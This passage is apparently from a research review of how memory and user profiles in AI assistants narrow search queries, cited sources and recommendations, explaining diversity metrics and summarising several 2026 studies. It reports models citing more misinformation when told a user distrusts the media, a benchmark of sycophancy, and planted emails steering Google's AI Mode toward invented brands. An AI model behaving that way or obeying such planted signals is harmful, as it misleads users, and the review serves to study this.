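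Even with perfectly equal shares, the index cannot fall below 1/*n* for *n* sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, remove that floor:

*H** = (HHI − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

This makes it possible to compare how unequally citations are shared in long and short lists, but it ignores the length of the list. A list of two sites with half the citations each scores 0, and so does a list of a hundred sites with one per cent each. The formula is undefined for a single site, so Shi and colleagues leave those cases out, which in a study of narrowing would mean dropping the narrowest results.

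The study also shows that results can differ depending on whether concentration is measured for each household or for all households together. It followed the websites American households visited from ChatGPT and from Google. With all households pooled, Google's visits were 3.47 times as concentrated as ChatGPT's. Within a single household's week, ChatGPT's visits were no less concentrated than Google's, and among weeks with at least five visits from each service they were more concentrated, with an average index of 0.107 against 0.075 for Google. Different households probably visited different specialist sites. For example, two people who each read one newspaper each have an index of 1, but pooling them gives 0.5 if the newspapers differ. A study of narrowing should therefore calculate the index for each user and then average.

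Researchers also have to decide what counts as one source. Carragher and Carley found that grouping news sites by owner raised the index by a median factor of 1.30. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts Baidu's encyclopaedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform as separate sources because users see separate labels. Combining them would suit a reader worried about one company's influence, and would make Baidu's results, already the most concentrated in that study, look even more concentrated.

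### Overlap between two lists

A tester can also compare the results with and without the profile directly. The Jaccard index divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items in both together:

*J*(*A*₀, *A*₁) = |*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁| / |*A*₀ ∪ *A*₁|

Two lists of eight that share six items contain ten different items, so *J* = 6/10 = 0.6. In the earlier example with twenty options, the generic answer had six of the eight suitable ones, so at least three of the five options in the profiled answer must be among those six, and all five can be. The index therefore lies between 3/12 = 0.25 and 5/10 = 0.5, while useful-item recall is the same whatever the overlap. Swapping the two lists leaves the index unchanged, so it measures how far the profile changed the results but not which list is narrower.

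The Jaccard index also doesn't account for how often a source appears or what it contains. Li and colleagues compared the AI summaries that Google produced for Chinese and English versions of the same questions. Across all the questions, the two sets of sites had a Jaccard index of only 0.034, but the paired summaries were close in meaning, with median cosine similarities above 0.7 in every comparison. So a user can get much the same answer from almost entirely different sources.

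To take account of order, researchers use rank-biased overlap, whose formula appears in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024). At each depth *d*, it takes the agreement *g*(*d*), the proportion of the top *d* items that the two lists share, and averages these with weights that shrink further down:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) *g*(*d*)

The persistence *p* in rank-biased overlap lies between 0 and 1, and a low value puts most of the weight on the first few results. If two long lists are identical except that one swaps its first two items, their overlap at *p* = 0.9 is 0.90. If it swaps the fourth and fifth instead, the overlap is 0.98. Jaccard is 1 in both cases. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) uses Jaccard alongside Kendall's tau, an older measure of order that counts how many pairs of results keep the same order in both lists and how many switch.

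The formula for rank-biased overlap assumes infinitely long lists, so stopping the sum early lowers the score. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) compare the sources that four AI search engines cite from day to day, and stop the sum at the end of the shorter list. With *p* = 0.9, two identical lists of five sites then score 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 instead of 1. Their rank-biased overlaps (0.21 to 0.26) are lower than their Jaccard values (0.34 to 0.42), and they conclude that the order of sources changes as well as the selection. Some of that gap must come from the cut-off.

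When they sent an identical question to the same engine again within 24 hours, the cited sources had an average Jaccard index of only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the topic. An index of 0.4 between a profiled and a generic answer may therefore be ordinary variation. The useful measure is the difference from that baseline. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), for example, the index was 0.07 to 0.08 lower between answers to buyers with different descriptions than between repeated answers to the same buyer.

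### Differences between users and groups

The average Jaccard index over pairs of users measures how much people's results differ. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) reports an average of 0.58 for people who searched for the same election term on the same day, which is roughly what two people with eight results each would get if they shared six.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, subtract the baseline in a similar comparison. They work for the company Unusual and write partly for firms that want assistants to recommend their brands, but the method has other uses. They asked each question ten times for each of ten invented buyers. For the baseline, they split one buyer's ten answers into halves and compared the brands in each. They then compared the brands in all ten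 of one buyer's answers with those in another's. Larger collections of answers usually overlap more, and the main comparison uses ten answers a side while the baseline uses five, so the method probably understates the effect of the buyer's description.

Low overlap between users' results may serve them well. A person running a business alone and a manager at a large company should probably get different software recommendations. Jack and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the differences were helpful, because they had no standard for which brands suited which buyer.

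The attribute exclusion rate looks for useful options that an assistant withholds from one group in particular. For each user and option, Wang and colleagues record an exclusion if the option is useful to the user and the answer omits it. Then

attribute exclusion rate = exclusion rate among users with the attribute − exclusion rate among all other users

Suppose fifty invented users ask how to earn extra money, and twenty of them are in poor health. The assistant leaves out consulting, although it would be useful, for fifteen of the twenty (0.75) and for nine of the other thirty (0.30). The attribute exclusion rate is the difference, 0.45. A value of 0 means that the assistant leaves out the suggestion equally often for both groups.

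However, the formula can miss a serious difference because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who have no use for the option. If consulting would suit only half of the users in poor health, and the assistant omitted it for just those users, the group's rate would be 0.5. The rate for healthy users would also be 0.5 if consulting would suit all of them and the assistant omitted it for half. The difference would be 0, even though no user in poor health who could work as a consultant had been shown the option. Dividing by the number of users to whom the option is useful gives rates of 1.0 and 0.5, a difference of 0.5.

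Wang and colleagues treat a large value as evidence that the attribute causes the omission, but that goes too far when the users differ in several ways. In PRISK, for example, an invented user's age has to fit their education and profession, so a gap between young and old users might come from their jobs. Changing one attribute in an otherwise identical profile would show whether that attribute is the cause.

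### Who decides what is useful, and what counts as different

Every formula containing *U* depends on a judgement of what the user needs. Wang and colleagues use an LLM judge for this, a language model that scores or sorts the output of other models. They put 100 questions to a model on behalf of 50 invented users. A language model then extracted every distinct option from the answers, merged near-duplicates to form *V*, and judged whether each option would be useful to each user. Six people checked 34 of these judgements, which meant that they also had to judge what invented users would find useful. They agreed with the model 84 per cent of the time on average, but individual agreement ranged from 71 to 97 per cent.

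Small differences in judgement can change the result a great deal. In the twenty-option example, suppose the judge accepts two more items from the generic list as suitable, making ten useful options. Recall is then 8/10 = 0.80 without the profile and 5/10 = 0.50 with it. The apparent loss of recall from using the profile rises from 0.125 to 0.30, although neither answer has changed.

*U* becomes meaningless if the judge accepts nearly every option as useful. For the PRISK question whose generic answers listed five to nine options, the judge accepted all thirteen options as useful to all five users whose results the paper shows. In such cases recall equals coverage, and any short answer looks narrow.

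The list of all options is also limited, because it contains only what language models suggested. In a pilot with four questions, new options had almost stopped appearing after about twenty invented users. This shows that the model had run out of suggestions, but there may be good options that it never offers to anyone. Leaving those out doesn't lower an assistant's score on any of these measures, so measured recall will usually be higher than true recall.

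Grouping raises the same problem for distinct-k and class entropy. Zhang, Diddee and their co-authors trained a classifier that agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of test pairs. Tan and colleagues instead had an LLM sort all ten answers into groups at once. They compared its groups with those of two people using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two sortings agree on which pairs of answers belong together, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The LLM scored 0.76 and 0.79 against the two people, who scored 0.84 against each other.

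Even a consistent judge has to choose what to group the answers by. One of Tan and colleagues' test questions asks for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event, and the stored preference is that the user admires the American jazz guitarist Pat Metheny. With one memory system, all ten answers named Metheny, though some had him representing France and others the United States. The judge grouped the answers by musician and counted one kind. Grouping by country would have given at least two kinds.

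Broad categories can completely hide narrowing. For example, suppose a reader who once complained about immigration asks for ten news stories. Without the profile, the assistant offers three on politics, three on sport, two on culture and two on business, each about a different subject. With the profile, it offers the same number from each section, but all three politics stories are about immigration. Class entropy measured by section is 1.97 bits both times, so the profile appears to have had no effect. Measured by subject, entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 2.85. Very fine categories can also hide the narrowing, since both selections score 3.32 if every headline counts as its own category. Reporting the result at two or more levels of detail lets readers see whether a finding depends on the categories.

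## How a profile changes search queries and cited sources

A profile can change how an assistant words its search queries and which of the returned pages it cites. Narrowing at the query stage is harder to undo, because the assistant cannot rank, read or cite a page that the search never returned.

### The cost of searching only for what the profile predicts

Suppose the vegan user's profile predicts what they want 70 per cent of the time. On those evenings they are after a vegan restaurant. On the others they are booking for friends who eat meat, and need somewhere that suits the whole party. A restaurant of the right kind has a 0.5 chance of satisfying them, and one of the wrong kind has no chance. If the assistant searches only for vegan restaurants and gets ten, the chance that at least one satisfies the user is

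0.7 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 0.70

If it gets eight vegan restaurants and two that suit a mixed party, the chance is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁸) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.697 + 0.225 = 0.92

Eight vegan restaurants are enough for 99.6 per cent of the evenings when the user wants one, so a ninth and tenth add almost nothing. Replacing those two with non-vegan restaurants helps on evenings when the all-vegan list always fails. The best split is six vegan and four non-vegan, which satisfies the user 97 per cent of the time.

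This calculation assumes that the user looks at all ten results, that one good result is enough, that each result succeeds or fails independently, and that every request has exactly one right kind of answer. The advantage of mixing depends on the length of the list and on each restaurant's chance of pleasing the user. If each restaurant of the right kind had only a 0.1 chance, both lists would succeed about 46 per cent of the time, because the ninth and tenth vegan restaurants would add about as much to the chance of success as two of another kind. If the assistant named a single restaurant, it should name a vegan one, which would have a 35 per cent chance of success, compared with 15 per cent for another kind. With three names, two vegan restaurants and one other would succeed 67.5 per cent of the time, and three vegan ones 61 per cent.

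Varying the results can help the user even when the profile is very accurate. Suppose an assistant lists ten vegan restaurants, and any restaurant of the right kind has a 0.5 chance of suiting the user. Replacing the tenth with one that caters to a mixed party helps the user unless the profile is right more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

An assistant could produce the same mixture by ranking the results, but only if the search returned both kinds of restaurant. If the only query includes "vegan", the model receives ten plausible restaurants, and nothing in the results shows that others are missing. A second query without the personal detail would fix this but require one more search.

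ChatGPT can send several search queries for one question, but OpenAI does not say whether any of them leave out the profile. A model can also recommend a restaurant it learned about in training, even if the search finds no page about it, so a narrow query limits citations more than it limits recommendations.

### Methods that add the profile to the query

Researchers have published several methods that deliberately use a profile to change search queries or cited sources. They score most of these methods on whether they find what the user is already known to want.

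Some of these methods search the user's own stored conversations. *Personalize Before Retrieve* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) changes the question's embedding but not its words. A language model writes imitations of how the user might have phrased the question, along with a guess at the reasoning behind it. The system also calculates an "anchor", an average of the user's past remarks that gives the most weight to those most connected to others. It adds all of these to the question's embedding, which moves the search towards the subjects the user talks about most.

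On PersonaBench, a test of finding facts in a user's history, the average share of relevant passages among the top five results rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Shifting results towards familiar subjects makes sense when the answer is in the user's own conversations. In a web search, the same shift would favour pages on familiar subjects, and this kind of test could not detect the loss of other pages.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User-Aware Recall*, use the profile when scoring each stored memory:

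score = λ × (similarity to the query) + (1 − λ) × (similarity to the profile) + a small bonus

The bonus raises the score of a memory that matches the query in tense, subjectivity and certainty. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the vegan user asks where to take their friend Sam for a birthday dinner. A note that Sam loves steak has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.2 to the profile, so it scores 0.62. A note about the user's favourite vegan café has similarities of 0.7 and 0.9, so it scores 0.76. Before any bonus, the café note ranks above the more useful one, and if the assistant has room for only one, it will write its web query without knowing that Sam loves steak.

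Jiang and colleagues also train a model to rewrite the question, rewarding it for finding the right evidence and for an answer that matches the reference. Their system outperformed the memory systems they compared it with on questions about long conversations. These questions usually have one correct answer, so there is little variety of answers to lose.

Range matters more in deep research, where an assistant runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses the user's request and profile to write a set of narrower queries, which the system runs in parallel. A second component reads the results and sends further queries to fill gaps. The evaluation scores comprehensiveness, but the judging model compares each report with a document the user wrote, so it is unlikely to reward a relevant subject that the user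 never thought of. The score for personalised content discourages range, because a report gets full marks only if every element maps to a user need, "strictly excluding irrelevant content".

Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, train a model to rewrite the user's request before passing it to an unmodified research assistant. At each step the model can look something up in memory, ask the user a question, or stop and write the final request. In training it is rewarded for covering the personal factors that ought to shape the report and penalised for every lookup, with a larger penalty for every question to the user. Its reports scored highest for personalisation among the methods tested, and it asked about a third as many questions as a strong competing method. Fewer questions save the user effort, but a question such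 as "Is this dinner just for you?" is the simplest way to find out that the profile doesn't apply to tonight's request.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) describes MyScholarQA, which infers a profile from a researcher's chosen papers and proposes actions such as "find trivia QA papers". The user can edit or reject each action, and the system uses the approved ones to write its search terms. Twenty-one computer scientists tried it in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced. The most common problem with the actions they disliked was that they were too specific and would restrict what the report covered (43.8 per cent). Another 23.6 per cent strayed too far from the question. Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which outputs users would dislike, and none did better than always guessing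 the more common answer.

In a separate automated test, MyScholarQA's reports covered 91.4 per cent of the elements that a correct answer needed, against 88.9 per cent for ScholarQA, the system it was built on. This does not show that profiles broaden reports, because the test did not compare reports written with and without a profile. ScholarQA also received the proposed actions in its prompt, and these were a mixture of personalised and generic ones. However, ScholarQA turned everything into one search term, while MyScholarQA wrote several, so the result is consistent with the idea that several searches can protect breadth.

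Other systems try to decide when to leave a query alone. *HiMeS* (2026) describes an assistant that is instructed not to rewrite a question if it is unrelated to past conversations, or if the model cannot tell whether rewriting is needed. *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026) describes a video search system that learns when to rewrite from users' behaviour. It looks for cases where someone spent less than 2.4 seconds on the results of one search and more than 10 seconds on the results of the next, and treats the second query as a correction if its new words appear in what the system knows about the user. This is a sensible way to find queries that failed, but viewers who don't notice that their results are narrow will not search again, so the system gets no correction to learn from.

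*SPARK* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2026) comes closest to making breadth an aim. It proposes several agents with different roles and expertise, which search separately and then merge their lists. The usual way to merge, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each page 1/(60 + its rank) for every list it appears on and adds up the scores. A page at the top of one list scores 0.016 and a page in fifth place on two lists scores 0.031, so appearing on several lists helps a page a lot, but a page that only one agent ranks highly can still make the merged list. An assistant could merge a profiled search and a generic one in the same way. The paper lists diversity and coverage of subtopics among its hypotheses for later experiments.

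### The missing experiment on queries

As of early December 2026, no published controlled study appears to have measured how an assistant's memory changes the web queries it writes. The closest is an October experiment, described below, which measured how a memory changes the sources that models cite but held the search results fixed.

A formula in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), a paper about how often AI search engines cite a given website, makes it clear what such a study would need to separate. The paper uses it to compare an engine at two dates, but it works equally well for the same assistant with and without a profile. Let *h* be the chance that the assistant cites a particular page after sending a particular set of queries, and let E stand for the average over the queries it might send. With 0 for no profile and 1 for a profile,

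change in the chance of citation = (E₁ − E₀)[*h*₁] + E₀[*h*₁ − *h*₀]

The part before the plus sign is the query effect, which comes from sending different queries. The rest is the choice effect, which comes from treating the same results differently.

Suppose that without a profile the assistant always searches for "top restaurants San Francisco" and cites the Ethiopian restaurant half the time. With the profile, it uses that query only 20 per cent of the time, and then cites the restaurant with probability 0.4 because it now prefers places that call themselves vegan. The other 80 per cent of the time, it searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" and cites the restaurant with probability 0.05. The overall probability of a citation falls from 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. The query effect accounts for 0.28 of this 0.38 fall, and the choice effect for 0.10. A tester who kept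 the search results fixed would measure only the choice effect.

Measuring how a profile changes search queries in a commercial product is difficult because the profile may also influence searches that the product doesn't reveal. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* found that most of the sources ChatGPT credits are absent from the search results its interface exposes. Those sources came either from hidden searches or from no search at all.

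### How selective AI search is without a profile

Even without a user profile, AI search engines link to fewer sources than Google's ordinary results do. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries on eleven topics to several systems, with no user profile. Google's ordinary results gave nine or ten links per query. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cited a median of three sources with web search, close to the 3.4 domains per response in the comparison of six AI engines described earlier. Google's AI Overviews cited seven on average, but appeared for 57.8 per cent of the queries.

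The engines also favoured different websites. The 100 sites that the OpenAI model cited most and the top 100 in Google's ordinary results had 40 sites in common (a Jaccard index of 0.25). The top 100 lists for AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results had about 81 in common. Social media and forums supplied 13.4 per cent of Google's ordinary results and 0.1 per cent of the OpenAI model's citations. Encyclopedias and reference works supplied about 10 per cent of Google's ordinary results and 27.3 per cent of the model's citations.

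*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI search engines were less likely than ordinary search to use popular, educational or government websites, and more likely to use Google-owned sites. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that government sources had roughly equal shares in all the systems they compared.

An AI system may also cite a page but use little of it. Huang and colleagues broke 1,100 answers from each AI system into factual statements and used a language model to estimate whether any passage in each cited page supported each statement. Forum and social media pages cited in an AI Overview supported 22 percentage points less of the answer than the average page cited alongside them. Long pages seemed to contribute more than short ones, but most of that gap disappeared when Huang and colleagues averaged over a page's passages instead of taking the one that best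 supported the statement. The measure does not show whether an answer should have used a page more.

Huang and colleagues use "answer bubble" for differences between systems, and note that they did not measure personalisation. Their results describe the baseline that a profile would change. When an answer cites three sources, a profile that replaces one of them changes a third of what the reader can check. That source may well be an encyclopedia, so replacing it could broaden the selection. The queries date from around 2018 and the OpenAI model is old, so the exact figures probably differ for today's assistants.

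### Hagar's experiment on memory and news sources

The best controlled evidence on memory and citations comes from Hagar (2026), *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. The paper introduces TRACE, a software package that runs an AI agent repeatedly while changing one component at a time, such as its instructions, its tools or its memory of the user. Hagar first used it to test whether a short memory changes which sources models cite when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections.

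Hagar used three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). The five questions covered the consequences of the elections, the likelihood of fraud, how voters can stay informed, recent stories about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. For each question, Hagar prepared ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning publishers, according to AllSides ratings, and the tenth promoted a false or unsupported claim. The models could search and open pages, but the first search returned that question's ten articles whatever the query, and later searches returned nothing new.

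The ten memory conditions were a control with no memory and nine that placed a brief memory in a message hidden from the user, just before the question. Seven of the memories identified the user as a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor, a real estate broker, or someone who likes to read a named publisher from the left, the centre or the right. Another described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms. The last was a placebo about a houseplant on the user's desk.

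Hagar ran every combination of model, memory and question ten times, for 3,000 trials in total. Each repetition shuffled the articles into a new order, which stayed the same across models and memories, so each answer with a memory had a matched answer without one.

Hagar mostly looked at the first three articles each answer cited. Partisan balance is the number of right-leaning articles among them minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited, so it runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The table gives the average change across the six models.

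| Memory | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +33 points | 29 to 38 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +33 points | 28 to 37 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +39 points | 34 to 44 |
| Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
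| Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

A memory stating that the user liked a publisher had the largest effect, which differed between the Claude and GPT models. Without a memory, the Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten articles on average, and the GPT models between 2.6 and 3.1. Since the Claude models were already citing most of the articles, the memory mainly moved the favoured publisher nearer the top. For the GPT models, whether the publisher was cited at all often depended on the memory. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher, the rate at which that publisher appeared in the first three citations rose from 8 to 58 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, and from 24 to 78 per cent for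 both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Showing people a publisher they like often serves them well, but it could still narrow their results if it pushes out something else they need. Hagar reports which sources were cited more often, but not how many kinds of source each answer contained.

Party identity had a smaller effect. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one among three citations changes the balance by 0.67, so the Republican shift of 0.125 equals one such swap in about every five answers. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a clear shift individually. All six models leaned left without a memory, so the shift brought them closer to an even mixture. GPT-6.1 Sol's average balance, for instance, moved from −0.36 to about −0.12. Republican users saw different sources from other users, but by this measure their selection was less one-sided. Individual answers could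 still be lopsided, though, because a batch of half all-left and half all-right answers would also average zero.

The Democratic memory had no clear effect compared with no memory, but it produced a small leftward shift of 0.05 compared with the houseplant memory. Hagar suggests that models that already lean left have less room to move further. Neither occupation made a clear difference, although professors in the United States are mostly Democrats and real estate brokers are among the most Republican workers. The models therefore showed no sign of guessing a user's politics from their job.

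The media-distrust memory shifted citations to the right about as much as the Republican one. It also raised the share of answers that cited the misinformation article by an average of 6.3 points, but the effect varied widely by model. The share rose from 24 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6 to 20 per cent for Fable 5.1, though the Fable 5.1 rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It fell from 26 to 20 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. The three OpenAI models never cited any of these articles under any memory.

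The misinformation articles usually came late in an answer, and the effect on the first three citations was only 0.7 points. Hagar counted every citation, including those that criticised the article's claim, so the figure measures exposure, not endorsement. The memory also combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election itself, and the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

The houseplant memory made no detectable difference on average, which suggests that a memory's content matters and not just its presence. Two models did respond to it, with Opus 5.5 shifting right by 0.133 and Fable 5.1 including the right-leaning publisher 20 points more often. But six models and five outcomes make thirty such comparisons, and one or two should look significant by chance, so modest effects in a single model deserve caution. The averages in the table held up under several checks,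 including dropping any one question and excluding answers that cited web pages outside the ten articles.

Fixing the search results strengthens the experiment, because the memory could only change how the models chose among ten known articles. In terms of the formula above, TRACE measured the choice effect but not the query effect. With a live search engine, a model that remembers the user's theory about the election might search for evidence of fraud and get ten articles that mostly support the theory, or it might search for fact-checks and get articles that mostly contradict it. Hagar leaves live search and query wording to future work. TRACE logs every tool call, so a researcher could start by comparing the queries that the same model wrote with different memories.

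Audits of traditional search engines found little personalisation, and Hagar concludes that agents are more like personalised social media. That comparison may be too strong. Each memory in the study was a sentence or two supplied with every question, whereas a real assistant decides whether to use a memory, and real profiles contain many facts, so each may have less influence.

### Seeded emails in Google's AI Mode

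One test did use a live commercial product, AI Mode. The marketing agency iPullRank, which advises companies on visibility in AI search, tested whether the contents of a person's email change the brands that AI Mode recommends through Personal Intelligence. *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal* (Sussman, Tandoh and Dombrowski, 2026) compared a new Google account without the feature, a new account with Gmail and Google Photos connected, and Sussman's long-used account.

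The researchers chose eight categories, including running shoes, banks and coffee machines, and planted three brands for each. One brand appeared in photos, another was recommended in an email, and the third, also recommended by email, was one they had invented. They then asked AI Mode six kinds of question about each category and collected 1,922 responses between 30 March and 15 April 2026.

In the connected account, the planted brands appeared in 23.9 per cent of responses before the planting and 66.8 per cent afterwards. In the control account, they went from 21.9 to 18.9 per cent. Subtracting the control's change gives an increase of 45.9 points, which the agency rounds to 46. The share of the connected account's responses with a planted brand among the first three recommendations rose from 4.5 to 24.9 per cent. Brands planted in email appeared in 53.6 per cent of responses, against 10.5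 per cent for those planted in photos. Results changed most for hoodies, running shoes, smartphones and coffee machines, and barely changed for search marketing agencies. The effect was often strongest when the question asked for exactly three recommendations, which is consistent with a personal signal mattering more on a shorter list.

The agency has a commercial interest in the subject, and its test was small. All the seeding results come from one connected account, so a statistically significant difference between its responses and the control's is weak evidence of how other people's accounts would behave. The signals were also artificial, consisting of recent emails written to recommend a brand and sent to an otherwise empty inbox. An assistant that builds a profile from conversations works with messier material, and even in this test the planted signals often outperformed the real history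 in Sussman's account. The test also doesn't show whether the recommendations became narrower. The planted brands' share of all brand mentions rose by 7.2 points relative to the control, so other brands' share fell, but the agency doesn't report whether any useful ones disappeared.

Sussman and colleagues could see only AI Mode's answers, so for the real brands they can't tell whether an email changed the search query, the choice among results or just the final text. The invented brands had no websites, reviews or shop listings for a web search to find, yet they appeared in 35.7 per cent of the relevant responses, always without a citation. AI Mode must have taken them from the email itself.

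## How a profile changes the range of answers and recommendations

An assistant can often answer an open question, such as a request to suggest a musician or a way to earn extra money, from what the model learned in training, without searching the web. Researchers have measured how a profile affects these answers more thoroughly than how it affects searches, usually by asking a model the same questions with and without information about the user. Almost every comparison found that the information made the answers less varied. The size of the effect depends on how the system stores and selects its memories. It is much less clear how much the reduced variety harms users.

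### Asking for one recommendation ten times

MemBubble, a test that Tan and colleagues published in October 2026, uses 1,000 preferences that people expressed in real conversations with chatbots. The conversations come from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and cover 35 languages. A language model extracted the preferences, and other models checked that the user had expressed them and that they applied beyond a single task.

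Each preference belongs to a category with several reasonable alternatives. A model wrote a question about the same category in a different situation. For example, if a user prefers Python for a certain kind of cloud program, the question might be "Name one programming language to teach in an introductory high-school class." This model was given the category and the original situation but not the preference, so it could not hint at the answer. Python is a good answer, but so are several other languages. An assistant that answers Python every time is following the memory, because nothing in the question requires Python.

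Tan and colleagues kept a question only if five answers written without memory had a class entropy above 1.4 bits, out of a possible 2.32. This filter makes sense because a question that always gets the same answer can't show narrowing, but it limits the results to questions whose answers vary a lot without memory. The average effect on everyday questions is probably smaller.

To simulate a long history, they mixed the conversation containing the preference with others in the same language, for about 38 conversations per case. They asked six models each question ten times. In one condition, the model saw only the question, and in another it also saw the whole history. In the other five, a memory mechanism processed the history and passed on only what it selected as relevant. The table shows the average change across the six models, compared with seeing only the question.

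| What the model received with the question | Class entropy | Different answers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | +2.4% | +1.8% |
| MemoryOS: passages from past conversations and a description of the user | −21.8% | −16.5% |
| Simple retrieval: the five most similar conversations | −22.8% | −17.1% |
| MemoryBank: three entries from stored conversations and summaries | −39.6% | −28.6% |
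| A-Mem: notes linked to related notes | −39.9% | −28.7% |
| mem0: ten short facts extracted from the conversations | −46.7% | −33.9% |

Averaged over the five mechanisms, class entropy was 34.1 per cent lower than with no memory and 34.7 per cent lower than with the full history. Every mechanism reduced it for every model. The average drop was largest for GPT-6 Sol, whose entropy was 1.46 bits without memory and 0.67 with mem0, roughly equivalent to 2.8 and 1.6 equally common answers. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which started at only 0.76 bits. When GPT-5.6 Luna used a memory mechanism, it gave only one kind of answer in ten attempts to about 34 per cent of the questions, compared with about 6 per cent without memory and 9.5 per cent with the full history.

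The question about a musician for a diplomatic event, from the user who admires Pat Metheny, illustrates these numbers. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times out of ten, and Fela Kuti, A. R. Rahman and Burna Boy once each. With the full history, it named Yo-Yo Ma six times and three other musicians a total of four times. With four of the five memory mechanisms it named Metheny all ten times, and with the fifth, MemoryOS, nine times. Because the model already strongly favoured Yo-Yo Ma without memory, someone who asks once would mostly see one likely answer replaced by another. Only someone who asks again could notice the loss of alternatives. In the original conversation, the user had wanted help writing a short tribute to Metheny, which has little to do with diplomacy.

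### Why the full history narrowed answers so little

With the full history, the answers stayed about as varied as with no memory, even though the history contained the same preference as the memories. The memory system narrowed the answers by picking the preference out of the history and putting it next to the question.

One possible reason is dilution, since the tribute to Metheny is one conversation among dozens in the full history. A retrieval system, by contrast, selects whatever resembles the question, and it was likely to find the preference because Tan and colleagues wrote every question to fall in the same category. They tested the effect of history length by varying the number of unrelated conversations in 200 of the cases. With no unrelated conversations, the four more elaborate mechanisms gave between 1.24 and 1.39 fewer different answers in ten attempts than the same model without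 memory. With 100, the reduction was between 0.40 and 0.93. People who have used an assistant for years may therefore see less narrowing than new users, at least from any one preference.

Dilution doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 0.85 fewer different answers than without memory when simple retrieval passed on five conversations, and 0.88 fewer when it passed on twenty, which is more than half of a typical history. With the whole history, it gave 0.06 fewer. If only the amount of other material mattered, the result with twenty conversations should have been much closer to the result with the full history. Perhaps the order matters, or perhaps models treat text selected by a memory system as something they are supposed to use. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

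The full-history result also does not show that the models weighed the preference sensibly, because they may have overlooked it. That does no harm when the question is about a musician, but a model that overlooks a vegan's diet when recommending a restaurant has failed. The models also differed in ways that the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much variety with the full history as with simple retrieval, falling from 1.37 bits to 1.03, while GLM-5.3-flash rose from 1.14 to 1.36. The unrelated conversations may have led GLM to answers that it would not otherwise have given.

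Years of conversations would not fit into a model's context, so companies eventually have to select from them or summarise them. MemBubble did not test the memory of ChatGPT or any other commercial assistant, but a continually updated summary is more similar to the mechanisms that narrowed answers than to the full-history condition.

The five mechanisms differed widely, so how a system selects and summarises matters. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *OP-Bench*, which uses 1,700 questions about twenty invented users, whose profiles came from long simulated conversations. The benchmark tests for personal references that the question doesn't call for, sycophancy and repetition. Every memory system they tested scored between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent lower than the same model without memory. Simple retrieval generally lowered scores the least. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without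 memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and between 40.5 and 46.3 with three more elaborate systems.

The repetition test in OP-Bench comes closest to measuring narrowing. Hu and colleagues asked assistants several related questions, such as how to stay productive when working from home and how to manage distractions online, and measured how similar the answers were. The score is 100 when the answers have nothing in common and 0 when they mean the same thing. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 without memory, 63 with simple retrieval and 54 to 56 with more elaborate memory systems. This narrowing affects even people who never repeat a question, because the assistant keeps using the same few facts about them.

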